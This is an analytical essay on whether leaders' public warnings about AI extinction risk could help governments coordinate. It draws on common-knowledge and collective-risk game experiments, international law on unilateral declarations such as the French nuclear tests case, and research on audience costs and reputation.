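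The market differs from diplomacy in two ways that favour cooperation. The experiment made working together better for both players, so the results don't show how people would act in a prisoner's dilemma. Players also had no reason to doubt the loudspeaker, whereas governments may doubt one another's warnings. The experiment therefore tests only whether publicity works once people believe the message. Even then, an 85% cooperation rate is less reassuring when several governments must all cooperate.

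De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues (2019) reviewed this study and its successors in *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life*. They concluded that people are highly sensitive to the difference between common knowledge and merely shared knowledge, and use it strategically in many social situations. The Association for Psychological Science describes a later experiment in which participants sang an Adele song to judges over a video link. The singers were more embarrassed if they believed the judges knew that the singers could see them.

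In another experiment, Pinker and James Lee wrote stories in which one character offers a bribe, makes a threat or propositions a colleague, sometimes bluntly and sometimes with a hint. Readers then judged what each character thought the other was thinking, what each thought the other thought about that, and so on. Readers stayed certain at every layer when the character spoke bluntly, but became less certain with each layer when the character hinted. A communiqué that only hints at the risk of extinction could similarly leave governments unsure what the others think.

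Pinker's *From Game Theory to Gossip*, a summary of his 2025 book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...*, applies the idea of common knowledge to money and power. Experiments are better evidence than such applications because the researcher controls who knows what, while a historian studying a bank run has to guess.

### How well people recognise common knowledge

For governments to coordinate on a public event, their officials must recognise that it is public and understand what follows from that. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, tested whether people make this inference. They showed 57 people cartoons of two security guards, Sally and Edward, who see a student spill coffee in a library. In one version, the guards stand in the open and see each other looking. In another, bookshelves hide them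 from each other.

Participants then considered a sentence with 18 layers of what Sally knew that Edward knew that Sally knew. When the guards had seen each other, 89.5% agreed that such beliefs were justified however long the sentence grew, compared with 17.5% when the shelves had hidden them. An earlier study, which used written stories with 60 people, found a smaller gap in the same direction. Most people can therefore draw the conclusion David Lewis described without working through the layers.

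When neither guard could see the other, participants should have had no confidence that Edward thought Sally knew what he had seen, but they put it at roughly a third. An official who has read an alarming intelligence report might make the same mistake, assuming that foreign counterparts know how worried his government is and seeing no need to tell them publicly. The samples were small, though, and the researchers measured judgements about cartoon characters, not anyone's willingness to cooperate.

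In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020), players lost points or money by making the same mistake. The 802 participants were 680 online workers playing for a bonus and 122 students playing for no money. In the game, two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. Both would like to meet in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office. If one goes to the canteen and the other to the office, both receive a penalty that can be hundreds of times larger than the deduction for meeting.

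A player who arrives at 8:50 can't safely choose the canteen, because the colleague may arrive at 9:00. A player who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are early enough, but the colleague may arrive at 8:50 and go to the office for that reason. The same reasoning applies at 8:30, 8:20 and 8:10, so the only safe rule is always to go to the office.

Participants didn't follow this rule. They tried to meet even when they had the shallowest shared knowledge, and they kept trying after heavy penalties. They acted on almost no confirmations, whereas the players in Rubinstein's model are too cautious to act even on twenty. This suggests that a private assurance might persuade one state to hold back, but that the state could easily end up holding back alone. A public statement would then be useful mainly because it makes states' expectations of one another more accurate.

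### The same programme, heard alone and heard together

Laboratory players have no history with one another and nothing to lose outside the game. In *How Does Media Influence Social Norms*, Arias (2019) tested the effect of publicity in a real community, San Bartolomé Quialana, an indigenous town of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca, Mexico. He worked with UNESCO and a local organisation, which produced a 57-minute audio soap opera about a loving husband who becomes violent. Some lines described what listeners' neighbours supposedly thought, for example that citizens of Quialana believe beating women is wrong.

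Hills blocked the sound of the town hall's loudspeaker from reaching part of the town. Arias's team invited randomly chosen households within its range to listen together in a cafeteria, while the others in range could hear the broadcast from home. Outside its range, the team privately gave randomly chosen households a CD of the same programme and hinted that few others had it. The other households out of range heard nothing. Over the following days, the team surveyed 340 people in 200 households.

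The CD had no detectable effect. Compared with people who got the CD, those whose households the team invited to the meeting were 20 percentage points more likely to sign a petition for a support group on violence against women, and 20 points more likely to say they would intervene or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife. They also believed more strongly, by 0.65 standard deviations, that the community saw such violence as a serious problem. CD listeners had heard the same claim about their neighbours' views, but had no sign that the neighbours had heard it too.

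People who could hear the loudspeaker but received no invitation were more likely than households that heard nothing to think that the community rejected violence, but hardly more likely to sign the petition. The invited households were 16 percentage points more likely to sign. If this carries over to leaders, a televised speech might change what governments believe about one another, while a summit might also change what they do. But Arias could not separate the effect of gathering from that of conversations afterwards, and only about a quarter of the invited households came.

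Publicity also made people more pessimistic. People invited to the meeting were less hopeful than CD listeners that the next generation of men would be less violent. Arias suggests that the broadcast may have made clearer how common violence was without showing listeners what to do about it. A summit that publicly warns of extinction without announcing a plan could have a similar effect.

These findings come from one town, and the households cut off by the hills were not chosen at random, although the two areas were similar in the characteristics Arias checked. Most of the outcomes were also survey answers, so the public programme may have changed what people were willing to say more than how they behaved at home. Diplomacy has a similar problem, because governments can change their public statements without changing their behaviour.

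### Cooperation against a shared catastrophe

People coordinated to gain something in the market and canteen experiments, but leaders who warn about AI want governments to coordinate to avoid a loss. Experimenters have studied this kind of coordination with a climate change game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that reran the game, describes the rules. Six players each receive €40 and can pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, they keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, they have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing it all, depending on the version.

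A player who contributes a fair share of €20 has €20 left. A player who contributes nothing, in a group that fails, keeps an average of €36 when the risk is 10%, €20 when it is 50% and €4 when it is 90%. Contributing therefore makes clear sense only at 90% risk, and only if the others contribute too. Players contributed more when the risk was high, but even at 90% only about half of the groups reached the target. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most of the groups in the experiment narrowly missed it, so they paid most of the cost and still risked losing the money they had left.

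All six players knew the rules and saw one another's payments after each round. They had the publicly acknowledged danger that ControlAI asks of governments, yet around half the groups still failed. Common knowledge does help in similar games. *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition* (Deutchman, 2023) found in online experiments that people contributed more when the amount their group had to raise was common knowledge, because they were more certain that others would contribute. But players who know that everyone sees the danger still have to guess who will pay.

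Pledges can reduce this uncertainty. In a 2011 experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues, a computer made three players pay the maximum and the other three pay nothing for the first three of ten rounds, which left the first group with less money. When the players then chose for themselves, the richer ones went on paying much less. In another version, all six could announce before rounds four and seven how much they intended to pay by the end. These pledges were not binding, but they greatly increased the chance of avoiding catastrophe, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025). The richer players used their pledges to signal that they would make up for the poorer players' lack of money, and the poorer players trusted them.

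The states that lead in AI somewhat resemble the richer players, because they have the most room to hold back. A pledge by the United States or China would therefore probably matter more than one by a middle power with no frontier developer to restrain. However, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports on a similar game in which messages had no effect on committed free riders, though they helped cooperative players keep going after setbacks.

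### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Tavoni's players knew exactly how much they had to raise. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied players who knew that a catastrophic threshold existed but not where it was. They reported a first experiment in 2012 and a more detailed one in 2014. In the 2014 experiment, as Hurlstone and colleagues describe it, groups of ten bought poker chips that represented emissions cuts. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each, and every chip bought returned €0.05 to every player. If the group bought too few, each player lost €15.

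Before buying, players each proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, neither of which was binding. 80% of groups avoided the loss when players knew the threshold was 150 chips, but no group did when players knew only that it was between 100 and 200.

The payoffs explain why. Suppose the players have bought all 100 cheap chips and one of them considers buying an expensive one for €1. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within a range of 100 chips, that chip has about a 1% chance of preventing the loss. This chance is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the chip also returns €0.05, for a total of €0.20. The same calculation for the narrower ranges gives the values below.

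| Possible threshold, in chips | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

An expensive chip is worth buying only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. If the range is wider, each player does better by keeping the money, whatever the others do, although all ten would be better off if they all paid. This much uncertainty about the threshold turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Knowing about the catastrophe, and knowing that the others knew, didn't help the players.

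Barrett and Dannenberg's players chose only once, whereas governments can watch one another and adjust. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore used a ten-round game, much like Milinski's, with 240 people from the University of Western Australia campus. Some groups of six knew they had to raise $120, while others knew only that the target lay between $0 and $240. Before rounds one and six, the players proposed a collective target and pledged their own contributions. In two other versions, an unexpected warning halfway through narrowed the range, to $84–156 in one and $108–132 in the other.

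Of the groups that knew the target, 90% raised $120, compared with 30% of those that remained uncertain. The less precise warning brought the share to 40%, which is no real improvement with only ten groups in each version. The more precise warning brought it to 70%. The difference in success rates between these groups and those that received no warning could still be chance, but the warned groups paid significantly more in the second half. Average contributions were $119 with a known target and $101.40 without one. An earlier experiment by Dannenberg and others with the same two versions had very similar averages, €121.20 and €101.40, so the main effect has held up in a second laboratory.

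The pledges followed the same pattern. When players knew the target, or had received the precise warning, they proposed, pledged and paid nearly the same amounts. With greater uncertainty, they pledged less than they had proposed and paid less than they had pledged. These groups also had a common goal on record, the average of their six proposals, but it worked less well than knowing where the danger lay.

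Campaigners face the same difficulty with AI, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it. Even if leaders made it common knowledge that such a point exists, each government could still decide that one more step is probably safe. Scientists might help by estimating that point more precisely, but in both experiments a warning had to be very precise before it had much effect. Still, Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which players cooperated more when they faced a catastrophe with an uncertain threshold than when they faced only gradual harm. A leader who speaks of catastrophe may therefore achieve more than one who speaks of AI's "challenges".

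The stakes in these games were also modest. If each of Barrett and Dannenberg's players had stood to lose €95 or more instead of €15, an expensive chip would have been worth its price even when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. A government that expects uncontrolled AI to kill its entire population has far more to lose, relative to what it would give up by holding back, than a player with €15 at risk. Not knowing the threshold may give such a government a reason to stop early. A government that thinks extinction very unlikely is closer to the players' position.

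### From players to governments

The participants in these experiments include online workers, students, university staff and villagers, and presumably few of them had ever negotiated for a state. Diplomats might coordinate better, because they spend their careers working out what others know and intend, or worse, because they have instructions to follow and reasons to suspect the other side that the participants lacked. The direction of an effect, such as the advantage of a loudspeaker over a messenger, seems more likely to carry over to diplomats than its size.

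The climate games also differ from an AI race in how individual decisions add up. If one player pays nothing, the other five can still reach the target by paying more. But if a single uncontrollable AI system endangers everyone, five governments that don't build one can't make up for a sixth that does. However, only a few states can currently build frontier AI, so fewer have to agree.

The experiments may also underestimate how far a leader's promise can be trusted. Hurlstone and colleagues gave their players pseudonyms and paid them in sealed envelopes, so nobody could hold a broken pledge against the player who made it after the game. If a president breaks a pledge, other governments know who broke it, and he has to deal with them again the following year.

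## Why would a leader's public word carry weight?

ControlAI claims that leaders' public commitments carry weight between states. Lawyers and political scientists have closely studied whether they do, but mostly for promises and threats. Under international law, a leader's words can create an obligation if the leader undertakes to do something specific. A leader who says "AI poses an extinction risk" doesn't commit to doing anything, so any weight the statement has must come mainly from politics.

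### Who speaks for a state

An envoy who signs a treaty normally has to show "full powers", a document from their government authorising them to sign. Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties exempts heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers because of their office, so other governments need not ask whether they have consulted a cabinet or parliament. Without full powers, ambassadors and conference delegates can only adopt a treaty's text, which does not yet commit their state to it.

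The convention deals with treaties, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, applies the same presumption to unilateral declarations, which a state makes by itself. In *Armed Activities* (2006), the Democratic Republic of the Congo relied on a speech by Rwanda's justice minister, and Rwanda replied that a justice minister could not bind the country. The ICJ rejected that argument, observing that states increasingly let other ministers, and even certain officials, bind them on matters within their field. A technology minister's words about AI could therefore commit a state in principle, which supports ControlAI's decision to approach technology ministers as well as leaders.

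The presumption protects the listener, who can't be expected to know another country's constitution. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a note accepting its sovereignty over the Los Monjes archipelago. Colombia later set the note aside in its domestic law because the minister had no authority to write it, but never challenged the commitment internationally. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, cites this case in its *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006), which summarise what the courts had decided until then.

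### When a statement binds

In one of the earliest cases, a foreign minister's spoken reply bound his country. In 1919 Denmark wanted other countries to accept its sovereignty over all of Greenland, and its envoy raised the matter with Nils Claus Ihlen, the Norwegian foreign minister. Ihlen said his government would make no difficulties. In July 1931 Norway proclaimed that it had occupied part of Eastern Greenland, and Denmark sued in the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor. In *Legal Status of Eastern Greenland* (1933), the court held that Ihlen's reply bound Norway not to contest Denmark's claim, though it did not read the reply as a definitive recognition that Greenland was Danish.

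Ihlen spoke privately and in answer to a request, and Denmark had indicated that it would not oppose Norway's claim to Spitsbergen. The International Law Commission notes that lawyers dispute whether his reply was a unilateral declaration. His reply still shows that a private, spoken promise can bind a state. An understanding about AI between the United States and China would therefore not lack legal force merely because it was unwritten.

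The dispute over French nuclear tests is a closer parallel to a leader's speech. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the ICJ to declare France's atmospheric tests in the South Pacific illegal. France refused to appear. While the cases were pending, the French president's office announced on 8 June 1974 that France would be "in a position" to move to underground explosions after that summer's tests. Two days later the French embassy in Wellington wrote that the summer's atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". New Zealand's prime minister replied that this was not an unqualified promise to give up atmospheric testing.

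The French then became more definite. The president told a press conference on 25 July that he had made it clear this round of atmospheric tests would be the last. On 11 October his defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone pointed out that he had dropped the embassy's qualification, he agreed that he had.

By nine votes to six, the ICJ (1974) held that these statements, taken together, bound France. It therefore dismissed New Zealand's claim because there was nothing left to decide. No other state had accepted the French promise or given anything in return, and the ICJ held that neither was necessary. France had spoken to the whole world and had to assume that other states might rely on its words.

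This is the most encouraging precedent for anyone who wants leaders to commit themselves in speeches, but it is contested. New Zealand's prime minister had said publicly that nothing the French had told him amounted to an assurance. Judge de Castro, who dissented, thought France regarded its statements as political. The majority also had a motive for finding a promise, since doing so spared them from ruling on whether nuclear testing was legal.

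The promise was also narrow. When France resumed underground testing in 1995, New Zealand asked the ICJ to reopen the case, but the court refused because its earlier judgment concerned only atmospheric tests. A leader who promised that no company would release a superintelligent system might similarly leave companies free to build one and use it internally.

### Applying the tests to "AI poses an extinction risk"

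According to the International Law Commission, a declaration creates an obligation only if someone with authority makes it publicly, shows a will to be bound and states the obligation in clear and specific terms. Judges also consider the circumstances and how other states reacted, and they interpret an obligation narrowly if its scope is in doubt. They should be especially cautious when a declaration has no specific addressee, which is usually the case for a speech about the danger to humanity.

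A president has the authority to bind the state through a public statement. But saying that AI poses an extinction risk gives no sign that the president intends to do so, because it describes a risk without mentioning anything the state will do. A judge couldn't say what would count as a breach, since the state could even subsidise its AI companies without contradicting the statement.

A statement in the future tense doesn't necessarily bind a state. Rwanda had used reservations, clauses by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty, and one of them kept the ICJ from hearing genocide claims against it. Rwanda's justice minister then told the UN Commission on Human Rights that "past reservations not yet withdrawn will shortly be withdrawn". The ICJ found this too vague because she had not named that treaty or given a date, and called it at most a declaration of intent, "very general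 in scope".

Saying one is willing to negotiate creates no obligation either. Bolivia, which lost its coast to Chile in the nineteenth century, collected decades of statements by Chilean presidents and ministers that they were willing to discuss its access to the sea. The ICJ ruled in *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018) that none of these statements obliged Chile to negotiate.

The sentences in the table are invented, and the last column applies these judgments to them.

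| A leader says | Closest case | Probable legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| "AI poses an extinction risk." | None, since it mentions no act | No obligation |
| "We are ready to negotiate limits on superintelligence." | Chile's statements to Bolivia | No obligation |
| "We will soon restrict dangerous AI." | The Rwandan minister's speech | No obligation |
| "After 1 January 2028 we will let nobody in our country train an AI system larger than today's largest." | The French statements of 1974 | Perhaps binding, if the circumstances show that the leader intended this |

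Repeated speeches about extinction would be stronger evidence of a leader's concern than a single speech, but they would still not amount to a promise. The International Law Commission accepts that a series of declarations can bind a state even if none of them would have done so alone. In the French case, though, all the statements concerned the same specific act. Chile's statements were also numerous and consistent, but they showed only that it had long been willing.

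Signing the text together wouldn't change this by itself. In 1975 the presidents of Bolivia and Chile signed a joint declaration at Charaña in which they undertook to "continue the dialogue" about problems such as Bolivia's lack of access to the sea. Chile's foreign ministry printed the declaration in its treaty series. The ICJ accepted that the text could have been a treaty if the presidents had intended one, but found that its language about fraternity and solidarity made it a political document. It had already held in 1978 that no rule prevents a summit communiqué from being a binding agreement, but diplomats usually word communiqués carefully to avoid this.

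Bolivia also made two indirect arguments that a government might use if another state abandoned its position on AI. The first was estoppel, which bars a state from going back on its representations if another state relied on them to its detriment, but Bolivia could not show that relying on Chile's words had harmed it. The second was that Chile had created legitimate expectations, but the ICJ found no such general principle between states. A country that slowed its own AI industry because a rival had promised to do the same would have a better argument than Bolivia, but a rival that had only issued a warning would not have invited that reliance.

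### What the law can still do with a warning

A leader's warning can serve as evidence in court. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice gave particular weight to statements in which high-ranking officials acknowledged facts unfavourable to their own state. Officials rarely invent such facts, so a court has less reason to suspect a lie. By the same reasoning, a president whose country's companies lead in AI is more convincing when he calls their systems dangerous than a president whose country has no such companies and would like to slow its competitors.

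Such an admission could also make an existing duty easier to enforce. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible for the deaths of British sailors killed by mines in its waters, because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning. If a leader has publicly called AI systems built in his country a threat to human survival, his government can hardly claim later that nobody foresaw the harm they did abroad. No court has decided such a case about AI, and one could only do so after harm short of extinction.

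Enforcement is weak even when an obligation exists. The ICJ can hear a case against a state only if that state consents, and neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction in general. While the nuclear case was still pending, France withdrew from one of the treaties New Zealand relied on. If President Trump or President Xi made a binding promise about AI, other governments would mostly have to use political means to hold him to it.

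### Why anyone could make the same speech

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker has no reason to lie. A driver who signals a left turn, for example, wants other drivers to know where the car is going. In "Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing" (1990), Robert Aumann pointed out that players in some assurance games do have a reason to lie, because each wants the other to cooperate even if he doesn't intend to cooperate himself.

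In the worked example from the discussion of game theory, a state that races gets 3 more if its rival holds back than if its rival also races, whatever the value of D, the expected loss from a catastrophe. A government that plans to race therefore has good reason to give a speech about the dangers of AI to persuade its rival to hold back, and a rival that understands this should ignore the speech.

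People seem to be less suspicious than Aumann's argument suggests. Gary Charness tested it in "Self-Serving Cheap Talk" (2000) by letting one player tell the other what he would do. Messages helped the players coordinate, as long as the sender wrote the message before choosing. But his players had only small sums at stake, and governments have intelligence services whose job is to be suspicious. To persuade such a listener, a leader's statement should be one that would hurt an insincere leader more than a sincere one.

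### Audience costs

James Fearon proposed such a cost in "Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes" (1994). In his model, two states dispute a prize, and at every moment each can attack, back down or let the crisis continue. A leader who backs down loses the prize and also suffers an audience cost, the political damage from retreating after a public stand. This cost rises as the crisis escalates, so a bluffing leader has more and more to lose. If a state stays in the crisis anyway, its opponent can infer that it is probably serious. Fearon expected democracies to signal more credibly than autocracies, because voters can punish a leader who retreats. Audience costs can also lead to war, because after enough escalation neither leader is willing to back down.

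Fearon's idea about threats also applies to promises of restraint. Suppose the two leaders in the worked example each promise to hold back if the other does, and a leader who breaks this promise pays an audience cost of c. A state that races alone then gets 4 − D − c instead of 4 − D. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is now the better choice when p(D + c) ≥ 1, instead of when pD ≥ 1.

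The audience cost, c, has the same effect as additional fear of catastrophe. A government with D = 0.5 would normally race if its rival was certain to hold back, because racing alone would bring it 3.5 and joint restraint 3. If c is more than 0.5, the government keeps its promise to hold back even though it isn't very worried about AI. If the rival is only 80% likely to hold back, c must be at least 0.75 for the government to keep its promise.

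If a leader only warns about AI, the political penalty c for acting against the warning is close to zero, because a government that calls AI dangerous and then races to build it has broken no promise. The penalty for breaking a promise also depends on someone noticing. If a government can hide a project to build superintelligence, its public cannot punish it for the project.

### Do voters punish broken promises?

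Michael Tomz tested Fearon's assumption in "Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations" (2007). He asked more than a thousand American adults to imagine that one country had invaded another. Some read that the president had stayed out of it from the start. Others read that he had threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing. In both versions the invasion succeeded and American troops stayed at home. Yet roughly half of respondents disapproved of the president after the empty threat, compared with roughly a third when he had stayed out, a difference of about 16 percentage points. Many of those who disapproved said he had damaged the country's credibility.

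Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger suspected that some of these people disliked the threat itself. In "Decomposing Audience Costs" (2016), they added a version in which the president threatened to use force and then used it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% approve of a president who stays out, 50% of one who carries out his threat and 40% of one who backs down. Tomz's comparison would show a 20-point drop in approval, but 10 of those points would be due to belligerence and only the other 10 to inconsistency. In their real data, belligerence accounted for a substantial part of the drop, so earlier experiments had probably overstated how much people care about consistency. Hawks were more inclined to punish inconsistency, while doves were more inclined to punish the threat.

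A promise to restrain AI is not belligerent, so that part of the penalty should disappear. But some voters may dislike the restraint and applaud a leader who breaks the promise, if they believe their country has to win the race. Stephen Chaudoin found something similar for trade in "Promises or Policies?" (2014). Americans with strong opinions about protectionism hardly cared whether a trade policy broke an international agreement, while those without strong opinions cared more.

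Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz studied promises about a shared danger, climate change, in "The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements" (2022). In survey experiments with national samples of Americans, they varied how far the United States had honoured its Paris Agreement pledge and whether foreign countries criticised it. Foreign criticism made respondents more supportive of keeping the pledge. It worked best when the government had kept part of its promise, rather than all or none of it. Even then, the government could weaken the effect by arguing back. Democrats responded to foreign criticism more than Republicans did. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries.

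The last two results matter for AI. If allies have no special advantage as critics, a complaint from Beijing about a broken American pledge might have some effect. But a leader whose supporters are indifferent to foreign opinion would suffer little for breaking his word. All these experiments measured opinions right after people read a short description. Real voters may never hear of the broken pledge, or may care more about food prices.

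### Do audience costs appear in history?

Historians and political scientists who looked for audience costs in real crises found few. In "The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound" (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued that leaders avoid unambiguous threats because they want to keep their options open. They also found that the public cares more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier. When people worry about national honour, they do so whether or not the leader has made an explicit threat. Authoritarian opponents often fail to understand the domestic pressure that is supposed to make a democratic leader credible.

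In "Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis" (2012), the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises in which at least one side was a democracy. He asked whether a democratic government had deliberately used public statements to make it harder for itself to back down, and whether its opponent had understood this and given way as a result. He found little evidence that this mechanism had decided any of the crises.

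Defenders of the theory reply that its successes are hard to see. Kenneth Schultz explained the problem in "Looking for Audience Costs" (2001), before either critique appeared. If leaders know that breaking their word will hurt them politically, they will mostly keep it or avoid making the commitment. Historians then observe broken promises mainly when the leader expected little harm from breaking them. This is a fair objection to concluding from the historical record that audience costs don't exist. But it can't explain why Trachtenberg found so few opponents reasoning about audience costs, which can make a leader's word more credible only if the opponent recognizes them.

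In "Autocratic Audience Costs" (2008), Jessica Weeks weakened Fearon's contrast between democracies and autocracies by arguing that many autocrats also answer to an audience, the party officials or military officers who could remove them. Such leaders can make credible threats if foreigners can see that this elite is able to punish them. Foreigners can't easily judge whether President Xi faces such an audience. If American officials believe he doesn't, they will discount his promises about AI, even if that belief is wrong.

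The experiments and the history together suggest that audience costs are real but modest, and that leaders know how to avoid them, most easily by using vague wording. A leader who fears being held to a sentence will ask his officials to make it vaguer, so other governments have a reason to pay attention when he makes a specific statement.

### Warnings and promises

Almost all of this evidence concerns leaders who said what they would do, whereas ControlAI's proposal mainly asks them to say what they believe. A leader can go back on a stated belief more easily than on a promise, because he need only say that the facts have changed. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in "When Backing Down Is the Right Decision" (2012) that a president who backs down from a threat suffers less if he explains that he has received new information. New information about AI arrives every month, so a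 president who warned of extinction in spring could announce in autumn that his scientists now consider the systems safe, and few voters could contradict him.

A warning can still hurt a leader politically later if opponents can quote it. If a prime minister has said that superintelligence could kill everyone, a journalist can ask him at every press conference why his government funds companies that are trying to build it. He would have to act, retract the warning or look either reckless or insincere. This seems plausible, and campaigners presumably hope for it, but neither Tomz nor his successors tested it, since their respondents judged presidents who had said they would do something.

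Combining a warning with a promise would help. A leader could say that AI poses an extinction risk and that his government will therefore prohibit a named kind of system if certain other states do the same. The warning would explain why he has an interest in keeping the promise, and making the promise would show that he takes the risk seriously. The condition would protect his country from holding back alone. It couldn't bind the other states, because according to the International Law Commission, a unilateral declaration creates obligations for another state only if that state has clearly accepted them.

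### A reputation for honesty

A leader may also tell the truth because he wants foreign governments to believe him next time. Anne Sartori argues in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that a state caught bluffing loses its reputation for honesty, and its opponents are less likely to believe it in later disputes. Honest diplomacy can therefore work even when a statement carries no immediate penalty and voters aren't paying attention.

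Repeating the worked example every year shows how strong this incentive can be. Take a government with D = 0.5 whose rival trusts it until it first cheats, then never trusts it again. The government gets 3 every year if it keeps its word, but if it cheats, it gets 3.5 in the first year and 0.5 in every later one. Keeping its word is better if it values a payoff next year at more than a sixth of the same payoff this year, as nearly every government does.

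Reputation may be unusually weak at holding governments to their word on AI, however. Suppose that racing alone brings 8.5 instead of 3.5, and that the government values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's. It then keeps its word only if the competition has less than about a 24% chance of ending for good in any given year. If it thinks that whoever gets superintelligence first will never need to negotiate again, it has little reason to protect its reputation.

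Some researchers doubt that governments pay much attention to one another's records. Daryl Press examined several crises in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) and concluded that leaders judged an opponent's threats by its present power and interests and gave little weight to whether it had kept its word before. Press studied threats to fight, but a government deciding whether to trust a promise about AI may likewise ask first whether the other side's interests give it a reason to keep the promise.

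### Instructions to officials and words for later texts

Civil servants also learn what the policy is from their leader's public statements. An official who wants AI risk on the agenda of a summit can cite the president's speech when the finance ministry objects. Officials followed up on the Charaña declaration although it bound nobody. Ten months after the presidents of Chile and Bolivia signed it, Chile sent guidelines for negotiating an exchange of territory and offered a strip of coast north of Arica. The talks failed after Peru, whose consent Chile needed, proposed that all three countries share sovereignty over part of the area. The ICJ nevertheless called the negotiations "meaningful". But the presidents may have met because they already wanted to negotiate, in which case the declaration did little to cause the talks.

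Later texts may also repeat a leader's wording. In 1945 President Truman proclaimed that the United States had rights over the continental shelf off its coasts, and other governments responded with similar claims. The 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf included the main idea. The International Law Commission treats the proclamation as the starting point of a new rule that states accepted very quickly.

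Coastal states had a reason to copy Truman's proclamation because each one that did gained a piece of seabed. A state that copies a declaration on AI gives up a possible advantage, so the wording may spread more slowly, or only after governments have removed whatever would restrict them. Repeating a statement also doesn't make it more binding. In 1961 a Chilean memorandum repeated parts of an earlier diplomatic note, and in 1977 the foreign ministers of Bolivia and Chile reaffirmed the need to continue negotiating. The ICJ found that the later texts created no more of an obligation than the earlier ones.

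### Why states choose commitments that do not bind

A government that takes AI risk seriously might still prefer a political commitment, which is public but not legally binding, to a treaty. Charles Lipson gave four reasons in "Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?" (1991). Governments may want to avoid a formal and visible pledge, or to avoid parliamentary ratification. They may also expect to renegotiate when circumstances change, or need an agreement quickly. The last two reasons apply strongly to AI, because diplomats can spend years negotiating a treaty while companies release several generations of models.

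In "Hard and Soft Law in International Governance" (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal describe law as hard when its obligations are binding and precise and the parties let a court or another body interpret them. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects. They argue that soft law is quicker to negotiate, leaves states more of their sovereignty, and lets them cooperate before they know exactly what they need to agree on. It can also lead to a binding treaty later. On this view, a joint statement about extinction could be a reasonable first step for governments that can't yet say which AI systems to prohibit.

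A government that wants to look cooperative but intends to do nothing can easily sign a non-binding text, so its signature reveals less about its intentions than a signature on a treaty would. Lipson recognised that informal agreements are less reliable because states stake less of their reputation on them. Governments can make a political commitment more reliable by adding details, such as a date, a list of prohibited systems or a meeting at which each government must report what it has done.

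### What happens when the government changes

A leader's word carries less weight if a successor can discard it. Under international law a binding declaration commits the state, so it survives an election. According to the International Law Commission, a state may not revoke such a declaration arbitrarily. A court deciding whether a revocation was arbitrary would consider any terms in the declaration for ending it, how far other states had relied on it and whether circumstances had fundamentally changed. A new government could argue that progress in AI was such a change.

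A political commitment has no legal protection against a later leader abandoning it. In 2015 the Obama administration agreed to ease sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme, and told Congress that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement. President Trump left it in 2018, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. He might have been able to leave a binding agreement too, because treaties usually let states withdraw, and the United States has left the Paris Agreement on climate change twice after changes of president.

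Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith explain in "Trust and Cooperation through Agent-Specific Punishments" (2000) why foreign governments might judge a leader separately from the country. In their model, other states refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated, but resume cooperation with the successor. Voters then have a reason to remove a leader who cheats, and a leader who wants to stay in office has a reason to keep promises. But the successor hasn't promised anything, so a statement on AI would probably last longer if opposition leaders also endorsed it or parliament wrote part of it into law. A new government would then have to go back on its own word or repeal a statute.

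France promised in 1974 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and it has kept that promise under every later president. But the promise was easy to keep because France no longer needed atmospheric tests. The president's office had said in its first communiqué that the French programme was ready to move to underground testing. A government that stopped its companies from building superintelligence would give up something it still wanted, with nothing comparable to replace it.

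## Did earlier statements about shared dangers change what states did?

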